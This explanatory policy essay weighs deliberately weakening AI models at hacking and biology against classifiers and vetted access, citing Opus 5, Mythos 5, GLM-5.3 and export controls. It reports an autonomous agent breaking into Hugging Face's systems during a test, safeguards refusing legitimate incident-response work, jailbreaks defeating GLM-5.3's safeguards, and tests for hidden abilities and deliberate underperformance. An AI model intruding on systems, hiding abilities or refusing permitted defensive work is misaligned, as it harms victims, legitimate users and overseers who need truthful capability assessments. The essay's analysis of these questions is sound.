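Anthropic lifted the block on finding flaws, at which Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5, but kept the block on writing exploits, at which Opus 5 was weaker. That weakness may still have influenced the decision to lift the first block, since a flaw is less dangerous if the model that found it often cannot exploit it. But Anthropic could have made the same change for Fable 5. In August it cut Fable 5's biology handovers by a similar 85% by retraining the classifier, without changing the model.

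Biology is a clearer example of a less dangerous model getting looser safeguards. Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at long, autonomous research, where Anthropic expects most of the biological risk to lie, and gave it roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 therefore became the most capable model Anthropic offered to scientists in general, although Mythos 5 was better at this kind of work. Anthropic does not claim to have weakened Opus 5 in biology on purpose, but a developer that could do so precisely would get the same benefit.

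### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks should make weakness valuable, because they tie expensive protections to what a model can do. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1, similar to the threshold for Claude Opus 4: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known types of weapon.
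- CB-2: the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones.

Models that Anthropic treats as having crossed CB-1 need the classifiers and other protections described earlier, along with security against theft of the weights. Anthropic switches off its production safeguards when it tests capabilities, so removing the relevant knowledge could keep a model below a threshold, but adding a classifier could not.

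Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold reduces the incentive to weaken it. Anthropic finds this hard to tell for CB-1 and applies the protections when in doubt, as it did with Claude Opus 4. A developer that had weakened its model would therefore have to show convincingly that the model was below the threshold, because even small doubts would cancel the benefit. Anthropic also points out that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the protections are in place. After a company has built classifiers and secured its servers for one model, it saves little by keeping the next one below the same threshold. It would gain more by staying below a threshold whose protections it had not yet built.

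The thresholds Anthropic assesses in the Opus 5 system card concern weapons and the risks of autonomous AI, and it evaluates hacking separately. Its framework therefore does not explain why it left hacking out of training.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers of capable models risk sudden government restrictions. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own employees. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls this an unprecedented use of export controls.

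Anthropic disabled both models. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News describes as an 18-day standoff (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* summarises Anthropic's account that officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. That worry is the episode's best argument for weakening models, because a jailbreak matters only if the model behind the classifier can do something dangerous. A model without that ability gives officials less to worry about. The letter covered only the Mythos and Fable models, so Anthropic could keep selling Opus 4.8, which it had not trained on cyber tasks.

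However, the outcome of the dispute gave developers no reason to weaken their models. The government first authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned to the public in July with a new cybersecurity classifier rather than reduced ability. A company learning from this case would invest in classifiers that are harder to bypass and in vetting its customers.

### What a weaker model costs its developer

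A developer that weakens all its models at hacking gives up a valuable market in security work. When Fortune (2026) revealed in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos, shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11%. Investors feared that AI models would take some of those companies' business. OpenAI has a model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more capable and more permissive in June. The new version beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

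Most methods of weakening also take compute and engineers' time. Selective Gradient Masking had a compute penalty of about 5% on general subjects, so a developer would need about 5% more compute (1 ÷ 0.95) to make up for it. On a $100 million training run, that would add about $5 million, before counting the damage to adjacent subjects. Leaving cyber tasks out of training costs almost nothing, and Opus 5 still led on coding tests after being trained this way. But its hacking scores showed that this is also the least thorough method.

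Weakening a model in biology makes it less useful, mainly to scientists, and this was one of Anthropic's reasons for not relying on data filtering. A company can recover some of that usefulness by selling the full model to specialists, or by training one model with parts that can be removed for different groups of users, but then it has to keep and protect the dangerous version.

### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

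Customers can also leave. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agent was its own and that the break-in happened during a test of its models.

Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with a model from a leading US company, which it did not name (Fortune, 2026). The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the provider's safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as quoted by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Stack, the team ran the model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 logs.

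The switch meant using a model about as capable as older ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before the attack. The weaker model was evidently still more useful for reading logs, because the stronger one refused to do it.

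Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in publicising this story. But individual security workers have reported similar experiences. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a blocked request to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to explain how a piece of malware stole passwords and similar data, although the malware was designed to attack Claude Code itself.

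All three cases are about blocking, and they do not count against weakening to the same extent. If Hugging Face had used a model that could read attack code but was poor at writing exploits, the model's developer might have felt safe with a less strict classifier, and the analysis could have gone ahead. If the developer had instead filtered most text about computer security out of the training data, the model might have misread the logs. That could have been worse than a refusal, because after a refusal the team at least knew to look elsewhere.

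David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion from the episode, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily, because the limits only make American companies less competitive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is persuasive for tasks such as analysing logs, where an attacker can get around a block by downloading a free model. It does not apply to tasks that only the best closed models can do.

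### GLM-5.3 and the limits of one company's restraint

Restraint by one company can soon lose its effect, as happened with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. While Anthropic was keeping Opus 5 away from cyber tasks, Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise them in controlled environments to improve at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model.

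GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and 78.0%. The near-tie on CyberGym means little because the best models now score close to the maximum, which is why Anthropic has stopped using the test. Anthropic reports ExploitBench scores of 40% for Opus 4.8 and 70% for Opus 5, so GLM-5.3 is about halfway between them.

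On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The exact rate matters little, because anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away.

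Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so it had reasons to stress the danger. Other tests broadly support its view of GLM-5.3's ability. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

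Exploit counts complicate the contrast between the two companies. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 wrote 99 in its 410 runs of ExploitBench. If the set-ups were the same, the model that Anthropic had kept away from hacking practice wrote about twice as many exploits as the one Z.ai had trained for hacking. In that case, Opus 5's classifiers were still protecting abilities that attackers could not get by downloading a model.

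When a company holds an ability back, the most it can gain is the time until somebody else releases it:

time gained = date of a comparable open release − date the company could have released its own

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, so the gain was at most about 20 weeks. The interval is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

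Four months is still a long time at the current pace. AISI estimated in February that cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a lag of four to seven months leaves open-weight models with between 36% and 55% of the best closed models' ability. Restraint cannot keep a given ability from attackers for long, but it can keep them behind the best closed models for as long as all the leading companies practise it.

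### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The best evidence that delay has value comes from Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it generally. Instead, the company gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

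That number overstates the protection, because finding a flaw does not repair it. Someone has to write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Networks with outdated software and reused passwords, the kind that Opus 5 could already attack in AISI's tests, would gain little from the discovery of new flaws.

Critics think the effort is misdirected. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) draws a related lesson from the Hugging Face case, in which an American company defending itself against another American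 company's agent got more help from a Chinese model than from an American one.

The size of the danger is also in doubt. Nathan Lambert, the open-model developer who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month, as Blanco reports. This is weak evidence of safety, because a month is short and investigators would have trouble tracing an attack to the model when Z.ai cannot see what people do with their copies.

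Both sides are partly right, because the value of a delay depends on who has the ability in the meantime. Glasswing worked because defenders had a strong model and attackers did not. If Anthropic had removed the ability from every copy of Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained nothing, but nobody would have used the model to find those 10,000 flaws. Once attackers can download an equally good model, limits on closed models mostly burden the people who obey the rules. A weakened public model therefore makes most sense during the months when a company is ahead, alongside a full version for defenders.

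Giving defenders the ability early would achieve less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing a software flaw, which companies can often do within days. The case for leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of generally available models is therefore stronger for biology, but it also depends on other developers doing the same, particularly those who publish their weights.

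### Full ability for vetted users

The main alternative to weakening is to keep the ability and check who is asking. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, at first with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels that replaced it in October:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
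|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer when demand is high |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

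Individuals have to show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they also have to prove that they do red-team work, for instance with testers' certificates or a recent redacted report. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Most members have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some activities, such as extortion and large-scale data destruction, remain forbidden at every level.

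OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access for Cyber. The company limited an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. OpenAI gives vetted users more capability than the public by making them a special version that is better at security and more willing to help with it. With Opus and Mythos, Anthropic at first created this difference partly by leaving training out of the public model.

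Vetting users avoids the technical problems of weakening a model. It does not impair the model's other abilities, the company can withdraw access from someone who abuses it, and the company does not have to retrain the model when a new danger appears. Hugging Face's analysis would now fall under Defense Access.

But Hugging Face needed help at once, and even a two-day review is long during an attack, so a company has to enrol before it needs access. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and warned that approved users might still run into blocks. Small firms have fewer certificates to show than large ones. Anthropic also does not yet allow members to build security products that let their own customers query the model, so many defenders can benefit only indirectly.

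Vetting also leaves the full ability in the weights, so anyone who steals them or takes over an approved account can use it. Vetting cannot work once the weights are public. Z.ai's vetting of its partners lasted two weeks, until anyone could download the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose between releasing the ability to everyone, removing it, and not releasing the model.

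### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the US states with laws on frontier AI require developers to weaken models in particular domains. They regulate how companies deal with the risk but largely let them choose the means.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers several severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies that sign the code agree to keep these risks at an acceptable level with suitable safeguards. They can combine safeguards as they like, and the code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users.

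The code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but what that takes depends on how a company releases its model. A company that keeps its weights closed can meet the standard with classifiers. Once the weights are public, filtering the training data is one of the few listed measures that would still have some effect. This is the closest the code comes to giving a legal reason for weakening a model, although enough fine-tuning can undo filtering too.

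California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also centres on written safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic lists the California law and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers. It could satisfy both with classifiers and vetting, and neither required it to leave hacking out of Opus 5's training.

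These laws could still strengthen the incentive indirectly. A company that publishes a threshold has to explain what it will do when a model crosses it, and one option is to remove the ability. Regulators would then need a way to check that the ability was really gone.

### How an outsider can tell a removed ability from a hidden one

A model may fail at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, a classifier blocked the attempt, it refused, it has a suppressed ability that further training would bring back, or it deliberately underperformed. Outsiders can rule out more of these explanations when the developer gives them more access.

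A tester with access only to the public product can reword the request, translate it, supply missing facts and give the model many attempts. If any of this works, the model had the ability, but if nothing works, the tester has learned little, because a good classifier would produce the same result. The tester should also check which model answered, since the product may have passed the request to a weaker model, whose failure can be mistaken for ignorance in the model being tested.

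Testers can learn more if the developer gives them a version without classifiers or refusal training. Anthropic makes such "helpful-only" versions for its own tests. Results also depend on the time and computing power available. AISI thought that a higher token limit would probably have improved Opus 5's results on its simulated networks. AISI also tested early versions of the model, and a developer may strengthen or weaken a model between such a test and its release. Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by examining the model's written reasoning and internal activity. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no such underperformance.

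The most informative tests require access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. The tester can first train the model on harmless, unrelated text. If the ability comes back, it was hidden, as in the models that O'Brien and colleagues protected with circuit breaking. The tester can then teach the model part of the missing subject and see whether it also recovers facts the training did not include.

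A further check is to compare how quickly the weakened model relearns with how quickly a model that never saw the material learns it:

relearning ratio = tokens the weakened model needs ÷ tokens the ignorant model needs

A ratio near 1 suggests that the ability is gone, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it is hidden. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, with the strictly filtered model as the baseline that lacks the ability, the ratio is 13 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.14 for RMU and 92 ÷ 92 = 1 for gradient masking.

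Outsiders will rarely have the right model for this comparison, because somebody would have to train it from scratch without the material. They could use a public model of similar general ability, but then other differences between the two models would account for some of the gap in learning speed.

For a broad skill such as writing exploits, even full access to the weights may not show whether the skill was removed or only hidden, since a model that programs well can learn or work out much of it during the test. An auditor would also need the developer's training records and its definition of a cyber task. Without them, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it left hacking out of Opus 5's training. Developers therefore have less incentive to remove an ability thoroughly, because they cannot easily prove to customers or regulators that they have done better than a company that only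 hides it.
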